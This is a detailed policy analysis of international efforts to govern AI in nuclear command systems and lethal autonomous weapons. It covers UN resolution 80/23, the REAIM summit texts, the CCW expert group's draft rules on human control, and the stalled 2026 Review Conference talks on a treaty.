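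Russia had more fundamental objections. Its delegate said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider strategic balance, and wanted the discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states. He also called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on a definition of AI, let alone of human control. The lack of definitions is a real problem, and India, which abstained, also pointed to concepts on which there was no common understanding. But paragraph 3 calls on states to develop such understandings. Undefined terms are a reason to vote against a demand that uses them, but a poor reason to keep the subject out of the forums where states might define them.

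India added that AI might improve NC3 and that the Assembly should not stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan, by RSIS's account, thought the resolution was too narrow because it left out risks that AI creates outside NC3. Pakistan also objected that the resolution ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose.

A few days later the United States gave a more general reason when it opposed the broader resolution on military AI. Its delegate said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", though he welcomed talks outside the UN (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). He wasn't speaking about nuclear command, but rejecting "any and all" such efforts would likely rule out Mexico's text as well.

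The sponsors had already made concessions. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

### Promising control of the launch but not of the system

A state can promise that a human will decide on a launch and then vote against resolution 80/23 without contradicting itself, because the resolution's demand extends to every sensor, network and planning tool that serves that decision. A government might sincerely mean to keep the launch decision in human hands while it automates more of the rest.

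This explains the Chinese and Indian abstentions fairly well, but it explains the French and British votes less well, because their own formula already extends to informing and executing the decision, which covers most of what matters in NC3. Part of the difference for them may be who interprets the words. A government can interpret and revise its own pledge, but once the Assembly has adopted a text, other governments can cite it and ask that government to explain its conduct. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the opponents wanted to avoid such expectations, which even a non-binding resolution can create.

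Paragraph 2 calls for published doctrine, which is a further difficulty because nuclear powers deliberately keep parts of theirs vague. In the same round of debates, China objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and wanted each state to disclose what suits its own conditions. Its delegate was speaking about a Japanese resolution on disarmament, but the objection applies equally here.

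The opponents' votes limit what anyone can infer from their pledges. A government that has promised only to control the launch decision, and has declined to extend that promise, has given no assurance about the software used to warn its leader that an attack is under way. None of this shows that the opponents plan to automate more than they admit.

### The Global Commission's recommendation

The Global Commission's second core recommendation is about AI and nuclear weapons. In the headline, the Commission asks states for a legally binding agreement, but in the explanation it also accepts national declarations, which are a very different kind of commitment.

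An agreement would need definitions, which Russia and India both consider missing, and the consent of governments that would not vote even for a recommendation. If it covered more than the launch decision, the parties would also want a way to detect violations in one another's secret software. A national declaration requires none of this, and China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each say that they have already made one.

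Read with its explanation, the recommendation is much easier to meet but would change little for those four states. The other five would still have to do something to meet it. In the Commission's defence, if states used the same words in their declarations, those words could later supply the text of a treaty. A state could also go further by declaring that it intends to be legally bound, as the 1974 judgment allows. The Commission's fallback would be stronger if it asked for declarations of that kind. Anyone who cites the current recommendation as a call for a treaty is relying on its headline and leaving out the explanation.

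### What the REAIM summits kept and dropped

The broader formula has spread beyond the states that wrote it. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024), repeats the French, British and American wording almost exactly and adds the words "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". A state without nuclear weapons can therefore endorse the formula without seeming to approve of the weapons.

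The Blueprint's wording is weaker, however, than that of the three governments in 2022, who wrote of what they would do. It invites states and others to emphasise that human control is "especially crucial", and a government can emphasise this without undertaking to maintain such control.

The Pathways to Action, which came out of the 2026 summit in A Coruña, does not mention nuclear weapons. It takes note of the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI but not of resolution 80/23, which the Assembly adopted on the same day. It also takes note of the Global Commission's report and highlights its emphasis on responsible design, risk-based governance and oversight, but omits its nuclear recommendation. Together, these omissions look deliberate, but the text gives no reason for them.

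The 2026 REAIM text, the Pathways, omits the Blueprint's wording on nuclear weapons but expressly builds on the Blueprint, so a state that endorsed the Blueprint has not withdrawn anything by joining the Pathways. A state that supports only the Pathways has taken no position on nuclear weapons.

Some general language in the 2026 approach could still apply to nuclear command. It calls for decision-support software to "support, not replace" human judgement and for states to consider crisis-communication arrangements to avoid unintended escalation. But it makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the function, the technology and the balance of risks and benefits, whereas the Blueprint called for human control over every critical nuclear action, whatever the circumstances. Under the 2026 approach, a government could argue that a very fast warning system justifies less human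 involvement, an argument the nuclear formula was meant to rule out.

### Forums for the follow-up in 2026

Resolution 80/23 gave the General Assembly a second occasion to discuss the subject at its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The new agenda item doesn't oblige any government to report, but delegations can use it to ask each nuclear-armed state whether it has published the policy described in paragraph 2 and what that policy covers. A state that answers with the China-US sentence has addressed the launch decision but not the rest of NC3. In April 2026 the Observer Research Foundation judged the resolution a cautious step, held back by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

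The 2026 NPT review conference was an obvious forum for the five recognised nuclear powers, and the 2022 working paper came out of the same treaty process. But no outcome there could commit India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Among the five, only Russia has not made a clear pledge, so a sentence on the launch decision that all five accepted would add more than another French or British reaffirmation.

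Talks between China and the United States could go further than either forum, since the two have already made a shared pledge about the launch decision. But the pledge did not by itself open negotiations on nuclear weapons. A year later, in November 2025, the American delegate complained in the First Committee that China was building up its forces and had not engaged in meaningful arms control. A few days earlier, China had repeated that the states with the largest arsenals must make deep cuts before others join in. To extend the pledge to warning software, the two governments would have to tell each other more about how their command systems work, and they disagree widely on nuclear transparency.

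## What the draft rules on autonomous weapons say

Governments spent three years negotiating a text on autonomous weapons paragraph by paragraph. It creates no legal duties, but it records in some detail what they were jointly prepared to accept. By comparison, the promises nuclear-armed states have made about AI are mostly a sentence or two long.

The draft rules started from eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. Two of them are that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the US military academy. Others cover legal reviews, hacking and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. None of the eleven defines an autonomous weapon, bans one or specifies how much control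 a commander must have.

The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to fill those gaps with a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of talks from 2024 onwards. The Group adopted the result as part of its final report, officially on 4 September 2026, although delegates had stopped the clock and finished early the next morning. When in den Bosch presented the report a week later, he went through a definition, existing law and its prohibitions, human control, measures across the lifecycle, and accountability, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, covers the same ground in much the same order. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) That draft is a good guide to the structure of the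 adopted text, but delegations changed or cut much of its wording before September.

### Which weapons count

The December draft covers any integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator taking part in any of those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the target parameters beforehand. It also counts if it is only used to destroy objects, despite the word "lethal" in the category's name.

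Delegations argued at length over the word "identify". Roughly, a weapon identifies an object when it classifies it as a tank, for example, and selects it when it chooses that tank to attack. A weapon must perform all the listed tasks to meet the definition, so each added verb can reduce the number of weapons covered. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers feared this effect when the chair restored "identify".

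Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch gave his own reading of the final definition, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. He read it as covering systems based on what they are "capable of", regardless of their designers' intentions or their main function. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode meets the definition even if its crew usually fires it by hand.

He also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. If the officers planning the attack have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as one formation of vehicles, the weapon apparently falls outside the definition. If they have only described a category, such as tanks, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition covers the weapon. This distinction will be difficult to apply because a formation can scatter while the weapon is in the air, and a weapon that then searches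 for similar vehicles is selecting targets itself.

### How far existing law reaches

The December draft restates that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. It also repeats the old safeguard that custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty covers a case.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch gave a slightly broader summary, saying that human control serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which can include human rights law. Either way, the elements do not cover police use of such weapons in peacetime.

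Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus only after recording its interpretation of the text. It reads each "must" as reflecting duties that a state already has, and does not accept that those passages state settled customary law. If other governments read the text this way, the text adds no new duties, even as a political commitment.

### A ban on some systems and limits on the rest

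Diplomats call the draft's structure the two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the second regulates all others. Switzerland named this "essential logic" as one of its tests for the final draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), also an automatic transcript.

Most of the first tier of the December draft was already law. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using them to attack civilians, which is illegal with any weapon. According to a commentary on the Lieber Institute's site, the Group's final report does little more than reiterate existing law, which seems right for this part of the text.

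The most useful prohibition in the December draft bars the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) traces this rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so it isn't new either, but it gives a commander a definite question to answer before launch. The answer depends on the place and time as well as the weapon, so the rule might allow a drone to be used over an empty desert but not over a market. The rule probably survived into the adopted text, since it was paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft and Türkiye still listed a paragraph 32 among those containing a "must" on the final day.

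A related paragraph in the December draft told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Some observers called the exception a loophole. The chair replied that he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and one participant pointed out that he had left out that treaty's reporting duties. On 3 September the chair deleted the whole paragraph. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the first tier mainly covers the use of weapons, and a state that only builds or sells them has little to comply with beyond its own legal review.

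### What human control asks of a commander

The second tier rests on human judgement and control. Until late in the talks the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the December version lists measures by which states should ensure it. For a commander who is about to launch an autonomous weapon, they amount to roughly this:

- A human, within a responsible chain of command, assesses whether the attack is lawful.
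- The commander limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may carry out by itself.
- The system cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

The measures on this list do not require a person to approve each strike. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegations in an earlier consultation whether humanitarian law always demands direct oversight while a system selects and attacks, or whether people can exercise control beforehand. The December measures imply that people can exercise control beforehand. A commander who sends a weapon into a small area for ten minutes has controlled it to some extent, even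 if nobody watches it.

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition, and some of its supporters would also accept limits set in advance. It differs from "context-appropriate" control mainly in cases where control is impossible. The amount of control that is "context-appropriate" varies with the situation, and its purpose is compliance with the law. If a state could show that a weapon complied with very little human involvement, there would be no further reason to object under that standard. "Meaningful" control is meant as a minimum, so a weapon that does not allow enough of it is unacceptable however well it performs. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that talks focused on legal compliance may play down the wider importance of human control over force.

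The United States opposed both phrases, and the chair seems to have compromised by using neither. He and Türkiye both described the final text as requiring "control and human judgment", without an adjective. This wording leaves states room to decide for themselves what form control takes, as Russia told the other parties they should. Türkiye immediately recorded that the words do not require "constant direct human control". Dropping "context-appropriate" may still look like a gain for the campaigners, because the text no longer expressly allows control to shrink with the context.

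### Before deployment and after an attack

The December draft says states should review a weapon's legality before deploying it, and again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. They should also test it in realistic simulations, train the people who will use it, and take steps against biased data and automation bias. Some observers complained that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them. The final version seems to require reviews, since Türkiye listed the paragraph on them among those that say "must". Türkiye added that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations, so the stronger verb may change little for a state outside Additional Protocol I.

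The duty to understand the weapon became weaker. In December, the draft required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood its capabilities and limitations. By 3 September, states only had to ensure that these *could* be understood. The chair explained that understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. That is a fair point, but a ministry could arguably meet the new requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody read it.

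On accountability, the December draft calls for a responsible human chain of command, interfaces that operators can understand, and internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations. The chair later shortened this part to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Even the longer version left each state to investigate itself, so a government could comply fully without any check by outsiders, which is the fifth level of adoption.

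### What the drafts gained and lost

The last full draft before December's was dated 12 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The chair's changes between these two drafts were much less extensive than later ones. He moved the text on human control from the part on existing law to the part specifically on autonomous weapons, and added examples of how states can make sure that people understand a weapon. He also removed a specific mention of AI models from the passage on bias, saying that he did not want to limit it to them.

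| Provision | In the drafts | In the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate" before human judgement and control | Present in May and December 2025 | Apparently dropped |
| Use only against military objectives | Present in May and December 2025, gone by July 2026 | Apparently still missing |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Missing in December 2025, back by July 2026 | Dropped |
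| Limits on manufacture, acquisition and transfer | Present in December 2025, cut on 3 September 2026 | Missing |
| Duties in design and development | Present in December 2025 | Dropped |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Present in December 2025 | Dropped |
| Legal reviews | A "should" in December 2025 | A "must", within each state's existing obligations |

In January 2026 several observers protested that the December draft had dropped previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft required all three, along with explainability, in a paragraph that the ICRC praised in its August paper. On 3 September the chair defended a paragraph containing terms, almost certainly these, that some delegations did not recognise from humanitarian law, and said he had added clarifications to keep it. The report the Group finally adopted omitted all four. Human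 Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text in this way.

The loss may matter little to commanders if the rule on anticipated effects survived, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. It matters more to engineers, who would have had a property to design and test for, and to investigators. Investigators need traceability to reconstruct why the system attacked what it did, and a commander's foresight is no substitute for it.

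### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted rules that go beyond existing law. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated both demands in November, after the Review Conference had given the Group two more years to develop an instrument. The ICRC also wanted to restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target and, as it has argued since 2021, by duration, area and scale of use. One example it gave in 2021 was limiting their use to places without civilians.

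The August paper proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. This wording resembles the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would not protect the crew of a tank, because the tank triggers the attack. The ICRC's main reason for the ban is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful killings. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a gesture may be what shows this. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

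For objects, it would allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become targets through their use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time. The ICRC says that earlier drafts contained this limit, although the December draft used the looser term "military objects".

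### A ship's gun and a drone over a town

Two weapons show how far the elements text and the ICRC's proposal differ in practice: a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, and a drone that an officer sends over a town for 40 minutes to find and destroy enemy vehicles. Both fall under the Group's definition because a person sets the category of target and the machine finds individual targets.

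| Use | Elements text | ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gun fires at incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gun fires at any small boat that approaches | Depends on the commander's assessment | Forbidden |
| Drone hunts tanks in the town | Depends on the commander's assessment | Permitted type of target, but probably the wrong place |
| Drone hunts pickup trucks that fighters use | Depends on the commander's assessment | Forbidden |
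| Drone hunts fighters on foot | Depends on the commander's assessment | Forbidden |

The rules are easiest to apply to the gun in its usual role of shooting down missiles. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) describes most existing autonomous weapons as defensive systems that work under human supervision and fire by themselves only when people would be too slow. A missile is a military objective by nature and carries nobody, and over open sea the crew can anticipate where the shells will fall. In a busy strait with airliners overhead, the effects rule might require the crew to narrow the arc of fire or go back to manual control. The rules are harder to apply to the boats because many of them are civilian, and the ICRC would not leave the gun to determine which ones are.

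Much depends on how many civilian vehicles the drone will encounter. In an invented example, it recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for military, and the town has 10 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles.

- Correct detections: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False detections: 0.01 × 2,000 = 20
- Share of detections that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 29.5, or about 32%

If the officer knows the military vehicles are in a depot and confines the drone to the area around it, where there are only 50 civilian vehicles, the false detections fall to 0.5, and 95% of all detections are correct. The software is the same in both cases, so all the improvement comes from the limit on area. A shorter mission would help similarly because fewer cars would drive past. This is why both the December draft and the ICRC's proposal strongly emphasize such limits.

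Even with a good recognition rate, the officer must also judge proportionality. She can estimate at launch how many people are near the depot, but she doesn't know who will be standing beside a particular tank half an hour later. Under the elements text, she might still approve the mission if she thinks the limits are tight enough. Another officer with the same facts might refuse, and both could claim to have followed the text. Under the ICRC's rules on trucks and people, neither would have that choice.

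She could also watch a particular convoy, choose it as the target and send the drone after it. The mission would then probably fall outside the definition on the chair's reading, and only the general law of war would apply. A state that dislikes the elements could describe many missions this way.

### Speed and precision

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that the alternatives may be worse. A missile detected 20 kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in about 67 seconds. If several come at once, a crew that must approve each shot may well lose the ship. On land, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be artillery, or a frightened soldier who fires at an approaching car because waiting might kill him. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when the evidence is poor, and it can hit exactly the right vehicle with a small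 warhead. It also keeps working when the enemy jams the link to its operator. Russia told the other parties that these weapons can significantly reduce harm, and the UN General Assembly has recognised, in milder terms, that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. If the machine does make fewer mistakes, a rule that keeps it out of towns would lead to more civilian deaths.

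The argument from speed is a weak objection to the ICRC's position, because the ICRC would allow the missile-defence gun. Speed matters much less for a drone that has 40 minutes to find a truck.

Precision is the stronger half of the argument, but it conflates hitting a target with choosing the right one. A weapon can hit exactly the vehicle it aims at and still have aimed at the wrong one. A guided missile with a human operator also hits precisely, so the autonomous drone has an advantage only when no operator can see the target or keep the link, and then nobody can correct its mistakes either. A fault in its software would also recur in every drone that runs it, whereas one soldier's panic affects one checkpoint.

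Whether the drone would still do better on average is an empirical question, and the answer may change as recognition improves. An armed force that wanted to show that its drones do better could publish error rates for its drones and its soldiers in similar streets. The reliability and traceability requirements that delegations removed in September would have helped produce these figures.

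## Why there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons

The elements text left open whether the eventual instrument would be legally binding. The CCW's parties could have settled that at their five-yearly Review Conference in November 2026. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, largely because of how the CCW makes decisions.

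### How one party can stop a decision

Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes if no party formally objects, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent. If it objects, the others have to change the proposal, persuade the objector or give up.

Every step requires consensus. A conference needs it to adopt its agenda, give a working group its mandate and approve its own final report, and the working group needs it to approve its report. A party that doesn't want to be seen blocking a treaty can therefore object earlier, to a procedural matter such as the agenda.

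Russia has done this before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) recounts that at the parties' 2024 annual meeting, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the others restricted the role of observers, and the parties ended up meeting informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reports that delegations skipped the general debate and that the meeting's president, from Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

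A decent argument for consensus is that military powers join the CCW because nobody can outvote them there. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties, and a rule that all five accepted would be very valuable. In 1995 the parties did ban blinding laser weapons. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays the Guardian's claim that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. This is true of limits on using a weapon, which the parties last tightened in 1996, for mines, but in 2003 they also agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions.

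### The "dream mandate" of 2021

By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, states had discussed autonomous weapons for eight years, and 68 of them were calling for a legal instrument, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*, a Turkish report that draws on Reuters. Its sources named Russia, India and the United States among the opponents, and The Japan Times (2021) also listed Japan among them. The American delegation pointed to the weapons' benefits, including precision.

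The parties could agree only that the Group of Governmental Experts should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The American delegate called this "a dream mandate" for every country because it ruled nothing out (Fortune, 2021). That openness was also its weakness, and the ICRC told the conference that its decisions were "missed opportunities" to move towards binding rules.

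Two years later the parties gave the Group a narrower task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that this committed the CCW to three more years without treaty negotiations. The Group did produce the elements text in that time.

### Five days in November 2026

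At the Seventh Review Conference, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding instrument. They wanted states to agree on it within a year, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting. In early October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. France and some others favoured a mix of binding and non-binding measures, according to Інше ТВ's *Росія гальмує спробу ООН врегулювати питання «роботів-убивць» зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), which relays Euronews.

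On Monday 16 November, delegates did not get to any of these proposals. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. It complained of the EU's "irresponsible behaviour", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, stopped the meeting before noon and moved the delegations into private consultations. Six hours later he was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

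Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was trying to stop the EU from denouncing the war there. Neither motive has much to do with a treaty, but Russia's objection took time the treaty's supporters needed. Diplomats said it also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

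On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, some in passages unrelated to the main dispute. Yet an anonymous diplomat told AFP that positions had moved closer during the week and that only one delegation was actively opposing a process centred on negotiations. Other diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president because several states outside the convention had been shut out of the talks. The conference finished shortly before five on Saturday morning.

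It gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Thöni explained that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The Associated Press quotes "elaborate" in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, also used the word with reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", but it relies on a French-language Swiss broadcaster, and the French verb *élaborer* can be translated either way.

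The verb was already "elaborate" in 2021, but its object has changed from "possible measures" to an instrument. The Group must now also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Elaborating an instrument differs less from negotiating one than the fight over the word suggests, since delegations that argue over a text paragraph by paragraph are negotiating in any ordinary sense. The supporters failed to get a commitment that the work would end in a treaty. If the Group's recommendation also requires consensus, an opponent can block it in 2028.

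Russia was probably not the only government opposed to a treaty mandate. Its loud objections gave others that disliked one less need to object themselves, and consensus decisions leave no voting record that would expose them. The final two-year mandate leaves the legal status of any outcome open, which the United States could accept, though it had wanted five years. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch had already accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

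The procedural disputes also kept the parties from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols, Anews reports, although a Review Conference is held for that purpose.

### Why 163 votes in New York changed little in Geneva

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. Every UN member can vote both times, so the two vote totals differ mainly because attendance differs.

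| Year | Main request | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163, 5, 9 | Vote normally follows in December |

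The 163 votes in favour on 29 October 2026 were cast in the General Assembly's First Committee, according to the ICRC, quoted by Anews, though some news reports attribute them to the full Assembly. Five countries voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025.

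Support has stayed roughly level while the request has become much stronger, which is a real achievement for the sponsors. But in New York five opponents lose to 163 supporters, and in Geneva any one of them can win. Four of the five are parties to the CCW. (North Korea never joined.)

The 163 also include governments with quite different aims, since a state can vote for negotiations without promising to accept a binding result. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some point expressed support for a binding instrument, but only a little over 95 that did so during the November conference. By August, over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements text. According to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that group had grown from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, when a group of African states joined.

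The majority has also chosen to keep sending the matter back to the CCW. In 2025 the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the elements in their expert group. Opponents of a treaty encourage this, probably in part because of the veto. A delegate who spoke against the first resolution in 2023 called the expert group "the only and best forum", according to the UN General Assembly record, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) still considered it the best forum two years later.

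### The case for a treaty, a softer text or neither

States that want a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are hard to predict and cheap enough to spread fast, and that it is hard to establish who is responsible for their mistakes. They also think time is short. In November the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Brazil had called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states in September, and Algeria had done the same for the African states.

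Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Although Ukraine depends heavily on drones, it gives up little for now by being open to a protocol, because a protocol binds only the states that join it.

China also says it favours a binding instrument, "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". An earlier Chinese paper to the Group gives some idea of what China might agree to ban. It used the label "unacceptable" only for lethal weapons that work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning on their own. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so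 banning it would place almost no restriction on China.

The United States is the main advocate of a non-binding text. During the conference it said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, so it does not reject the principle of human control. A voluntary text has some advantages. Governments need not ratify it, they can revise it as the technology changes, and military powers may sign terms they would never accept as law. It should also be quicker to produce, but the American plan would have taken five years, while the seven states proposed to finish a treaty in one year.

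The Guardian's account also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. That is doubtful for France and Germany. Both had joined a United Nations (2025) working paper from 44 delegations that were ready to move to negotiations, and Euronews reported that France wanted some measures to be binding. The same Guardian account says that European states supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. A government can be ready to negotiate and still hope for a non-binding agreement, which would explain most of the discrepancy.

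Russia and Israel hold that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. India has called a binding instrument premature and wants to keep the subject in the CCW. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. In September, Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, still listed India with the United States, Russia and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

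The argument that existing law is enough has some force. A treaty that spelled out some duties might suggest that whatever it left out was allowed, and much of the elements text repeats existing law. But the same argument would have counted against the protocols on mines and blinding lasers, and Russia and Israel accepted rules on both. States wrote those protocols because general duties left too much to each commander's judgment. The same problem arises when an officer sends a drone over a town, because general law sets no specific limit on the mission's area or duration.

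Verification seems a more serious difficulty. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other. A government that kept to a treaty would have little way of knowing whether its enemy did. This is a reason to doubt how well a treaty would work between rivals, but the same problem affects voluntary commitments, which give rivals even less reason to comply.

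### A treaty made elsewhere

Supporters have one way to get around the veto without leaving the convention. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 lets any party propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties, one more than the 65 needed for a majority, had said they were ready to negotiate on the elements text.

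Some of the 66 states that are ready to negotiate would surely hesitate, however, to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus. An opponent could therefore attend the conference and claim a veto.

States that want a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. After the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines fell short of a ban, Canada invited the governments that wanted one to negotiate among themselves, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and that text took 15 months from the first meeting in Oslo. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch mentioned the 15-month figure in November when she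 rejected the American timetable.

The usual objection to an outside treaty is that the states that make most of the weapons would ignore it. About 160 states now belong to the landmine treaty and about 110 to the cluster-munition treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

The two precedents only partly support the objection. Parties to the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, the legal trade in mines nearly stopped, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. But Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with both. Several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, as Le Poidevin reports for Reuters. The treaties seem to have restrained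 governments that did not expect a major war much better than those that did.

Autonomous weapons are likely to be a harder case for a treaty than landmines. Landmines were old, simple and of modest military value by the 1990s, and their victims were easy to photograph. Armies now badly want drones that can find their targets when the enemy jams the radio link, and outsiders may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target.

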